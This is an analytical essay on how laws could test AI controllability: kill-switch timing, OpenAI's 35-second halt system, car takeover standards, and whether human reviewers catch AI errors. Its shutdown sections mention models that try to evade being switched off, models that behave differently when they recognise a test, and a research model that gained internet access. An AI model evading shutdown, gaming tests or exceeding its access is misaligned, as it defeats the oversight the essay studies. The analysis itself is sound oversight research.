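In the full sense, controllability is a property of the deployment. Testing every deployment separately would be impractical, but aviation offers a reasonable compromise. Crews may use automatic flight guidance systems only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions. The provider of the ordering agent could similarly test it with trained buyers at up to 200 orders a day, publish those conditions as operating limits, and add limits on payments and permissions. A factory that wanted to go beyond these limits would have to run its own trials. The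 model's developer would supply test results on obedience and evasion, and everyone would know when those results no longer apply.

The table below matches the main legal phrases with properties and possible measurements. "None" means that the phrase is too broad to test.

| Legal phrase | Property | Where it belongs | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Duly monitor its operation" (AI Act) | Overseers can see the system's states | System | Share of planted faults that appear on the overseer's screen, and the delay |
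| "Properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" (AI Act) | Overseers' knowledge | Deployment | How often overseers correctly predict where the system will fail |
| "Remain aware" of automation bias (AI Act) | Overseers' state of mind | Deployment | None; the rate at which they accept planted errors is a substitute |
| "Correctly interpret" the output (AI Act) | Overseers' reading of results | System and deployment | Share of outputs that overseers explain correctly |
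| "Disregard, override or reverse" the output (AI Act) | Reversibility | Deployment | Share of outputs that people can undo within a set time |
| Halt "in a safe state" (AI Act) | Interruption | System | Time from command to halt; share of halts that end in a state listed as safe |
| Intervene and take over "at any time" (Chinese model law) | Constant availability of transfer | System | Takeover success at random moments; longest period without a working channel. None for the literal wording |
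| "Continuously supervise and control AI" (Chinese model law) | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Discover, intervene in, block and recover (May 2026 guidelines) | Response to violations | System | Success rate and delay at each step, for planted violations |
| "Operational loss of control" (May 2026 guidelines) | Agent acts outside its operators' direction | Deployment | Incidents per 1,000 hours of use, once somebody defines an incident |
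| Users keep the final decision (May 2026 guidelines) | Authority over actions | System | Share of listed high-risk actions that run without approval |
| "Reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (EU Code of Practice) | Obedience and inability to evade | Model | Compliance rate in trials; none for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| "Effectively overseen" (AI Act) | All the overseers' abilities together | Deployment | None; coverage × detection × remediation is a rough substitute |
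| "Meaningful human oversight" (draft SAFE AI Act) | Unclear | Unclear | None until an agency or developer specifies the levels |
| "Safety and controllability" (May 2026 guidelines) | Any of the above | Unclear | None |

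## Testing whether a system can be stopped or taken over in time

Stopping and taking over are the parts of controllability that testers can time. Car makers have the most practice at this, because a driver may have only a second or two to correct a fault, and their industry already grades hazards by how many drivers would correct the fault in time.

### Controllability classes in cars

ISO 26262, a voluntary standard first published in 2011, deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a motor that accelerates by itself. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability, meaning how likely the driver or other people involved are to avoid the harm. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and D brings the strictest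 design and testing requirements. For a hazard that could kill and that can arise in everyday driving, controllability changes the level as follows:

| Class | Share of drivers or other road users who can avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Practically all | None |
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

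The standard suggests that random hardware faults should cause a level D hazard less than once in 100 million hours, and a level C hazard less than once in 10 million. Moving a level D hazard from C3 to C2 lowers it to level C, which allows ten times as many dangerous faults and saves the manufacturer money.

The evidence for such a move can be weak. For C2, the standard accepts a trial in which 20 ordinary drivers face the fault and all avoid harm. As with 20 test questions on one risk in the Chinese chatbot standard, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 14%, but C2 allows at most 10%. Showing that 90% of drivers can avoid harm takes 29 drivers without a failure, and showing 99% for C1 takes 299. The standard notes that a trial for C1 may not be feasible, which leaves engineers to rely on expert judgment. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), on electric motors built into car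 wheels, identifies controllability as the rating that is hard to express as a number.

Experts seem to agree with one another when they rate controllability. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders*, Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2015) had expert motorcyclists rate faults in tests on real motorcycles. For unintended acceleration, the riders gave similar ratings, which ranged from C0 to C3 depending on how strong the acceleration was. But the classes describe how well ordinary road users can control a fault, and experts may agree that they can handle a jolt that would throw a novice.

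An AI law could copy the basic idea by grading an agent's hazards according to the share of trained operators who stop it before damage occurs, and requiring stronger safeguards where few do. The law would need a wider scope than ISO 26262, though. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the standard counts only harm to people, not to property, and covers only malfunctions. It would not cover an agent that deleted a company's database because it misread an instruction, since the harm is to property and the misreading is probably not a malfunction. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has applied the concepts of ISO 21448 to a generic system that drives on highways and hands control back to the driver when necessary.

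### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157, the source of the simulated careful driver, also contains a precise takeover rule. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, automated lane keeping allows the person in the driver's seat to stop watching the road at up to 60 km/h under the regulation's original version and 130 km/h under a later one. When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that the driver must resume driving.

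1. The warning starts and the car keeps driving itself. As UNECE explains, any built-in display that the driver was using for something else switches off.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning escalates and includes a physical signal, such as a vibration.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a "minimal risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the warning started. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe fault, it may begin at once.

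The system must also check beforehand that a driver could respond. It looks for at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or a touch of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it does not find them, it warns the driver and issues the transition demand 15 seconds later.

At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds after a warning. Braking takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so if the driver does not respond, the car may travel more than half a kilometre between the first warning and the stop. For an event the system can foresee, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires a warning early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For a sudden event, the car has to respond without the driver's help until the driver takes over or the car stops.

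Experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and other researchers pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. But some drivers take much longer. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers resumed control at motorway speed when nothing was urgent. The median time was about 4.5 seconds, or about 6 seconds when drivers had been busy with another task, and the slowest driver took almost 26 seconds. Responding quickly also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' warning decided faster than those given seven, but generally made worse decisions.

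A pass mark for takeover should therefore be based on the share of drivers who have the car under control within the time allowed, not on the average time they take to touch the wheel. It also needs a rule for drivers who don't respond. The hypothetical requirement of a takeover within five seconds in 198 of 200 trials did not cover the other two. Under Regulation 157, the car stops itself if the driver doesn't respond, so a sleeping driver is a foreseen case with its own test.

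### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

Software laws have been less exact. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, this meant stopping a covered model's training, its operation, and the operation of all derivatives "controlled by a developer", including copies and modified versions. The bill would also have required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down resources that customers were using to train an advanced model, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

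The word "controlled" created an exception for copies outside the developer's control. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed the clause after developers of open models protested that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still objected in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might turn off. The exception in the final text largely answers her objection, but it would also have let a developer publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and satisfy the clause by stopping its own servers while thousands of copies ran elsewhere. Only the bill's other duties, which applied before release, would have restricted this.

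The clause also set no pass mark, because the bill did not define "promptly" or prescribe a test. The bill did provide for outside audits and a statement of compliance to the Attorney General. An auditor could have asked for a demonstration, but would have had to use their own judgment to decide whether four hours was prompt.

The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act divides shutdown into separate abilities. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) would require companies to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce output), withdraw users' access, and suspend particular accounts. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would also have to be able to cut a system's computing power or disable single capabilities, and they might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. A tester could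 try each of these abilities in turn, which is a clear improvement on a requirement for "full shutdown". Officials could check compliance through audits and on-site inspections. The bill gives no time limit beyond "as soon as practicable", though the Department of Homeland Security could set one in its rules.

Critics doubt that such a law would help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirement and do no more. Any pass mark could have this effect, though it matters less when the alternative is no requirement at all. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that a mandatory switch gives attackers a target. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption device with built-in government access,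 in which researchers found a serious flaw within a year. The worry is reasonable, and testers can examine it by counting how often unauthorized people manage to trigger the halt.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that Control Room, a central system for its research computers, can end a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the mechanism. Every research job gets an identifier, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether Control Room permits the job to continue. After a halt order, Control Room refuses permission. The delay comes from a cache that stores recent permissions briefly so the software doesn't have to contact Control Room for every request.

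A test could confirm one strength of the design. Control Room rejects all requests if it breaks down, so a failure of the switch stops the models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

The 35-second figure covers only the last part of the delay. In the September incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.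 If those hours count from the alert, the model had about 165 minutes in all. A 35-second switch would have shortened only the delay between a person or program deciding to stop the run and the run ending.

To become a legal test, the figure would need several additions:

- *A starting point.* Control Room's clock starts when the order arrives. A law could start it at the first forbidden action or at the alert, which would include detection and decision.
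- *An end point.* CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. If the model has already started a script that deletes files, the script may continue. The clock should stop at the last action, not the last output.
- *A scope.* The figure applies to research systems. OpenAI takes down models that serve customers by other means, for which it has not given a comparable figure.
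- *Conditions.* According to CIOL, OpenAI has published no independent results for different operating conditions. A halt on a quiet morning proves little about one during a network failure.
- *A sample and an outside tester.* An inspector could halt 300 running jobs without notice over several months. If none took longer than 35 seconds, fewer than 1% of halts would probably exceed the limit.

A stop order also takes longer to reach every machine when a job runs on many of them. If each machine stores a permission for up to 35 seconds and renews it at a different time, an order sent at a random time takes an average of 17.5 seconds to reach one machine. A job spread over 100 machines would take nearly the full 35 seconds to stop everywhere, so a demonstration on a single machine would make the switch look faster than it is.

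### What a stop test could measure

An authority wants to know much more than whether a system meets a single time limit. The measures below apply to most systems that act on their own.

| Measure | How to take it | How a company could look better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | From alert or order to the last action, reported as the slowest 1% of trials | Starting the clock late; reporting the average |
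| Share of copies halted | Compare the company's list of running copies with records of computer use | Leaving unregistered copies off the list |
| Actions completed meanwhile | Count entries in the logs of outside services | Counting only the agent's own log |
| Share reversible | Try to undo every action within a set time | Testing with easily reversed tasks |
| Halt under load | Repeat at peak use and with part of the network down | Testing at quiet times |
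| Halt without an operator | Raise an alert and have nobody answer | Warning staff of the trial |
| False halts | Count halts that nobody authorised, and users cut off by mistake | Leaving out complaints |

Outside records matter for the second measure. According to Diario TI, OpenAI continuously checks for research jobs that bypass Control Room, but a regulator would have to see the results to rely on them.

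Taken together, the first four measures show how much an agent can do before it stops. An invented company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy takes one action every five seconds, or 0.2 per second. If the halt takes 35 seconds, then:

copies × actions per second × seconds to halt = 1,000 × 0.2 × 35 = 7,000 actions.

If 1% of the actions are irreversible, that makes 70. With a delay of 165 minutes, as in September, the same fleet would take almost 2 million actions, about 20,000 of them irreversible. If ten of the 1,000 copies miss the order and run for another hour, they add 7,200 actions, more than the whole fleet took during the 35 seconds.

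An authority could also use this calculation in reverse. If it accepts at most 20 irreversible actions per emergency, this fleet, which takes two per second, has ten seconds to halt, so its 35-second switch fails. The company could build a faster switch, run fewer copies, slow them down, or require approval for irreversible actions. If approval cut irreversible actions to 0.1% of all actions, the fleet would have 100 seconds and the existing switch would pass. Someone would still have to justify the limit of 20, and a simple count wrongly treats a mistaken email as equal to a mistaken bank transfer. But unlike a time limit alone, this approach gives companies a reason to make their agents' actions reversible.

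The halt should also work without the model's cooperation, since a model might try to avoid being switched off. As described, Control Room meets this condition because the refusal happens outside the job. Another approach is to cut off what the agent needs to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product by MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that blocks an agent's credentials, its keys to other systems. An operator can apply the block to one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says the block holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". A buyer or regulator could test this by instructing an agent to try.

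### Where a stop test does not help

A developer cannot halt a model whose weights other people have downloaded. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* explains that even software a supplier still manages is harder to stop on a customer's own machines than in a data centre, because the supplier needs remote access and the user must not have disabled it. AI chips that work only with a valid licence could change this. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such chips in 2024, but they would not affect the older chips that people already own. For now, a law has to either treat published weights as failing the stop test, which would in effect ban publishing the models it covers, or exempt them, as SB 1047 did. If it exempts them, it has to rely on tests done before publication, because the developer cannot undo publication.

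Stopping a system can also cause harm. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in practice shut the models down worldwide. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order "standardless". Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue more generally that lawmakers have not made clear who may trigger an AI kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The June case shows why a test should also count the users who lose service even though the order did not cover them.

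For a hospital or a power grid, the safest response to a fault may be to keep running in a simpler way. A switch that blocks everything when it breaks is sensible for research but could be dangerous in these settings. SB 1047 would have required developers to take account of disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting down a model, but it did not specify how. The Kill Switch Act's backup services are a better starting point for a test. In a simulation, a tester could halt the AI that balances a regional grid and time how long the older software and its operators take to bring voltage and frequency back within their normal limits. To pass, the grid would have to complete this handover, because halting the AI is only the first step.

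Some harm happens before anyone can respond. An agent can publish a secret or send a fraudulent payment in a single action, which even a perfect off switch may come too late to prevent. Financial firms have long used software that acts faster than its supervisors can. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Staff were present and intervened, but they had misunderstood the fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that they made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly.

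An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic limits that block excessive orders before they reach the market. Knight had set a limit on the capital it was willing to risk, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. Testing how fast staff could shut the system down would not have revealed this, but sending orders above the limit through a copy of the system probably would have.

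## Testing whether human oversight catches errors

The staff at Knight Capital had the power to stop the software but misunderstood what was wrong with it. A stop test assumes that someone knows when to stop the system, which requires them to notice a mistake first. Article 14 of the AI Act also depends on people noticing mistakes, because it requires that they can "effectively" oversee systems. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets this wording as requiring more than a person's presence, but finds it hard to specify how much more because there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

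Many proposed checks establish only that oversight measures are in place. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. Their sample checklist covers whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. An employer could truthfully answer yes on all three points about a recruiter who approves every ranking within four seconds. Similarly, none of the seven oversight controls in the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues counts the errors that a supervisor finds. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes more searching questions, such as whether more than one person reviews each case, but the answers would still describe how oversight is arranged rather than whether it catches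 errors.

The legal scholar Ben Green made a broader version of this criticism in 2022, after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Green wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works. Article 14 does not explicitly require such evidence.

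### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Some of the clearest experiments come from medicine, where specialists can usually establish which answer was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

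Training does not seem to stop people from relying on wrong AI advice. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Their reasoning scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that they might have. In its experiment with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below what the participants achieved unaided.

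Hiring experiments look at bias, which shows up across many choices. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. The applicants for each of 16 jobs were equally qualified men of different races. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates without AI. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its preferences, and with a severely biased one they were only slightly less biased than the recommendations, as the trade publication HR Dive reports. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants selected the AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

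The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

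Without AI advice, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, but bias by nationality remained. When they used the generic AI, they discriminated against women, and Italians were also disadvantaged. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They did not override the AI selectively enough to remove its bias.

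Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy an AI system suggested 100 candidates, and the recruiter could check the list or skip it. The study divided women's chance of being chosen by men's, so that 1 means parity:

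- For the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, contacting the system's top suggestions automatically would have given 0.71.
- The candidates whom recruiters picked from the list gave 0.79.
- Adding the candidates they then found by their own searches gave 0.85.
- Recruiters who skipped the list and only searched gave 0.81.

Human review therefore removed part of the system's bias, and the shortlists were more balanced when recruiters had looked at the candidates more closely. But the recruiters decided for themselves when to check the list, so the two groups of vacancies may differ. One of the two researchers works at Jobindex. The company hides candidates' names, photos and gender, which many employers do not. The recruiters could also search the whole database, whereas a reviewer who sees only the AI's shortlist cannot add the people it left out.

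### Hit rates and false alarms

A legal test needs a measure that works for more than one of these settings. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as a signal detection task. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs on which the reviewer intervenes. A test needs both rates, because a reviewer who rejects every output has a hit rate of 100%.

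The two rates combine into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The value d′ measures how much more suspicious wrong outputs look to the reviewer, on average, than correct ones. A reviewer who intervenes at random has a d′ of 0.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 1% are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct decisions. The reviewer therefore catches 60 errors, misses 40 and intervenes needlessly 495 times, so only about one intervention in nine is justified. The reviewer's d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.05) = 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9.

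Reviewers with the same d′ can behave very differently, depending on how readily they intervene:

| Reviewer, each with a d′ of 1.9 | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely intervenes | 1% | 33% | 33 | 67 | 99 |
| Sometimes intervenes | 5% | 60% | 60 | 40 | 495 |
| Often intervenes | 20% | 85% | 85 | 15 | 1,980 |

Real reviewers may be less sensitive than this. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI's scores for educational videos, after the researchers had altered some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They rated how far they agreed with each score. A randomly chosen altered score had about a 77% chance of getting a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen unaltered one, counting ties as half. Under the usual assumptions of signal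 detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.

The mammogram figures also allow a rough calculation of d′, if a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as a hit and a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion counts as a false alarm. The inexperienced radiologists had a hit rate of 19.8% and a false alarm rate of 20.3%, so their d′ was about zero. They departed from correct suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones. For the very experienced radiologists, d′ was about 0.8. This method slightly understates the radiologists' ability to detect errors, because it counts as a miss any case in which they noticed the error but chose another wrong rating.

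### What pass mark a law could set

A minimum d′ would be a poor pass mark by itself because all three reviewers in the table would get the same result. A minimum hit rate could fail a system that lets fewer errors through than one that passes. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions. The first is wrong in 1% of them and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 40 get through. The second is wrong in 10% and its reviewers catch 95%, so 50 get through. A law that required a 90% hit rate would fail the first system and pass the second.

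The best reviewer also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a missed error does as much harm as 20 needless interventions, which might be realistic if an intervention only means that a colleague rereads an application. The total harm over 10,000 decisions, counted in needless interventions, is then:

| | 1% of decisions wrong | 10% of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 2,000 | 20,000 |
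| Rarely intervenes | 1,439 | 13,490 |
| Sometimes intervenes | 1,295 | 8,450 |
| Often intervenes | 2,280 | 4,800 |

The reviewer who often intervenes is the best choice for the error-prone system but worse than no review for the accurate one. If a needless intervention is as harmful as a missed error, as it can be when a doctor overrules a correct diagnosis, all three reviewers make the accurate system worse. Even review by the one who rarely intervenes results in 166 mistakes, compared with 100 without review. A reviewer should intervene when the chance that an output is wrong exceeds N / (N + M), where N is the harm of a needless intervention and M the harm of a missed error. If a missed error is 20 times as harmful as a needless intervention, that threshold is about 5%.

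A single pass mark for Article 14 therefore makes little sense. A regulator could set a pass mark for a single use, such as ranking job applicants, by fixing the ratio of harms and capping the total harm after review. Fixing that ratio is a value judgment, like weighing false alarms against missed melanomas. A lower minimum would require the provider to show that decisions are better with the reviewers than without them. The generic AI and its reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment might have had difficulty meeting even that standard.

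The reviewer's time also costs money. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a case where checking one line of a financial draft takes three minutes, checking every line takes 27 minutes, and a missed error takes up ten hours. Checking every line saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contain an error. When the paper tested an AI model as the reviewer, the model caught 32% of the defects when it could check one line, 48% with three lines and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but the employer weighs the same costs. As a system becomes more accurate, the employer has less reason to pay for thorough checks, and its calculation may leave out the harm an error does to the rejected applicant.

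### Rare errors, planted errors and limited competence

Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch requires many errors. With 100 errors, an observed rate of 60% is accurate to within about ten percentage points. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a tester needs 10,000 decisions to get 100 errors, which takes 167 hours to review at one minute per decision. Planting an error in every fifth case reduces this to 500 cases and a little over eight hours.

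But the shorter test would probably make reviewers look better than they are. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites the well-documented finding that people detect fewer signals when signals are rare and they have to watch for a long time. The mammogram study had errors in 30% of the later cases and the trial in Pakistan in half of them, so a reviewer who sees one error a week may do even worse than those participants. The remedy is to plant errors in real work over several months without telling reviewers when, and to remove them before they affect anyone. Airports already do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

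Planted errors may still differ from real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information. Litvak does not know how closely this mix resembles the errors in real papers. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that a person could identify only with knowledge from outside the video, which made their test fairer but probably easier. A tester can partly correct for the differences between planted and real errors by having specialists recheck a random sample of the decisions that reviewers approved. This finds errors that nobody thought to plant, as long as the specialists can recognise them.

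Sometimes no human can catch a system's errors. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a tool that finds tumours from patterns that human eyes can't see. A doctor asked to verify its output has nothing to check it against. If only later biopsies can show whether the output was right, the test should measure the tool's accuracy, and the law should not count the doctor's signature as a safeguard.

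Signal detection also needs a definition of an error, but discrimination may not show up as an error in any single case. Choosing either of two equally qualified applicants is defensible, and the bias appears only when one group loses most of the time. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that overseers cannot detect unfairness until somebody has chosen a standard of fairness. For discrimination, a ratio between groups, like the one for Jobindex, is a better measure than d′.

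Finally, a test result applies only to the deployment tested. Recruiters at Jobindex have to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, so a test in a quiet month would not show how well they catch errors in a busy one. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests after the AI or the staff change. Published operating limits, like those for the ordering agent, would make the cost of testing bearable if they covered the reviewers' experience and the number of cases per hour. Langer, Lazar and Baum also suggest running an experiment only where a checklist gives no clear answer. That saves money, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, as with the recruiter who approves everything.

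### Duties on workload, training and authority

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that deployers must support their overseers as well as choose competent, trained people with enough authority. A law could make these duties more specific. It could bar employers from giving reviewers more cases per hour than they had when they passed the test. The evidence from Pakistan suggests that a training certificate isn't enough, so employers should also have to show that trained staff catch more planted errors.

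Reviewers' authority to override a system is harder to test. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor warns that people may accept a system's decision because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it turns out to be right. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend guidelines on when to override, data for reviewers on their own performance and biases, and monitoring of the final outcomes. They also want reviewers to be able to justify overrides. Making justification compulsory could backfire, because agreeing with the AI would be less work than disagreeing. An employer could avoid this by also asking for reasons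 for a random sample of approvals.

Better design can also help people catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the six. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The light would not help with an error that all the models share. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* also found in two online experiments that changing what people were told beforehand or how the screen presented information affected how well they caught errors.

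Htin's article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest analyzes the problem through negligence. American courts often use a formula named after Learned Hand, the judge in the 1932 tugboat case. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose cost (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Htin argues that B has no clear meaning when the precaution is human vigilance that nobody can sustain. The law then blames the person for the system's failure. After the Arizona crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family.

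Htin would therefore tie the standard of care to what reviewers can actually do, and divide the burden:

- Deployers would have to design the work around human abilities. A judge might have to write down his or her reasoning before seeing an AI's risk score, for example. They would also have to train staff with simulated AI failures.
- Developers would have to show that people can oversee their system. If it caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised risk management standard.
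- Both would have to monitor the system after release and report failures, which would supply better estimates of P.

This puts responsibility on the companies that decide how hard the reviewer's task is. But Htin would accept adherence to a framework such as ISO/IEC 42001 as initial evidence of reasonable care. That evidence is weak because such frameworks mostly cover how a company manages risk, so a developer could have complete documentation while its customers' reviewers miss most errors.

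Trials of reviewers would make the Hand formula easier to apply. Suppose halving the reviewers' caseload would cost an employer €50,000 a year and prevent 20 wrongful rejections, each of which costs an applicant €3,000 on average. The precaution would prevent €60,000 of harm, so the employer would be negligent not to take it. If it prevented only 15, the harm prevented would be €45,000 and the employer would not be liable. A court could choose between these figures only if somebody had measured the share of wrongful rejections that reviewers caught at both workloads.

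## Who carries out the tests, and what a pass proves

In the EU, the company that sells a recruitment tool will usually be the one measuring how many of the tool's errors reviewers catch. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. The provider either assesses itself, under what is called internal control, or is assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for such work.

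### Which systems need an outside assessor

The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the rule for three groups of systems:

- *Biometric systems*, such as those that recognise emotions. The provider may choose either procedure if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body.
- *Systems in the other seven listed areas*, including recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The provider uses internal control.
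- *AI in regulated products*, such as medical devices. The provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which must then also cover the AI Act's requirements.

No cited standard yet covers the requirements for the systems themselves, such as accuracy and oversight. For now, every biometric provider, including sellers of face recognition software, therefore needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. Sellers of recruitment software assess themselves whether or not such a standard exists.

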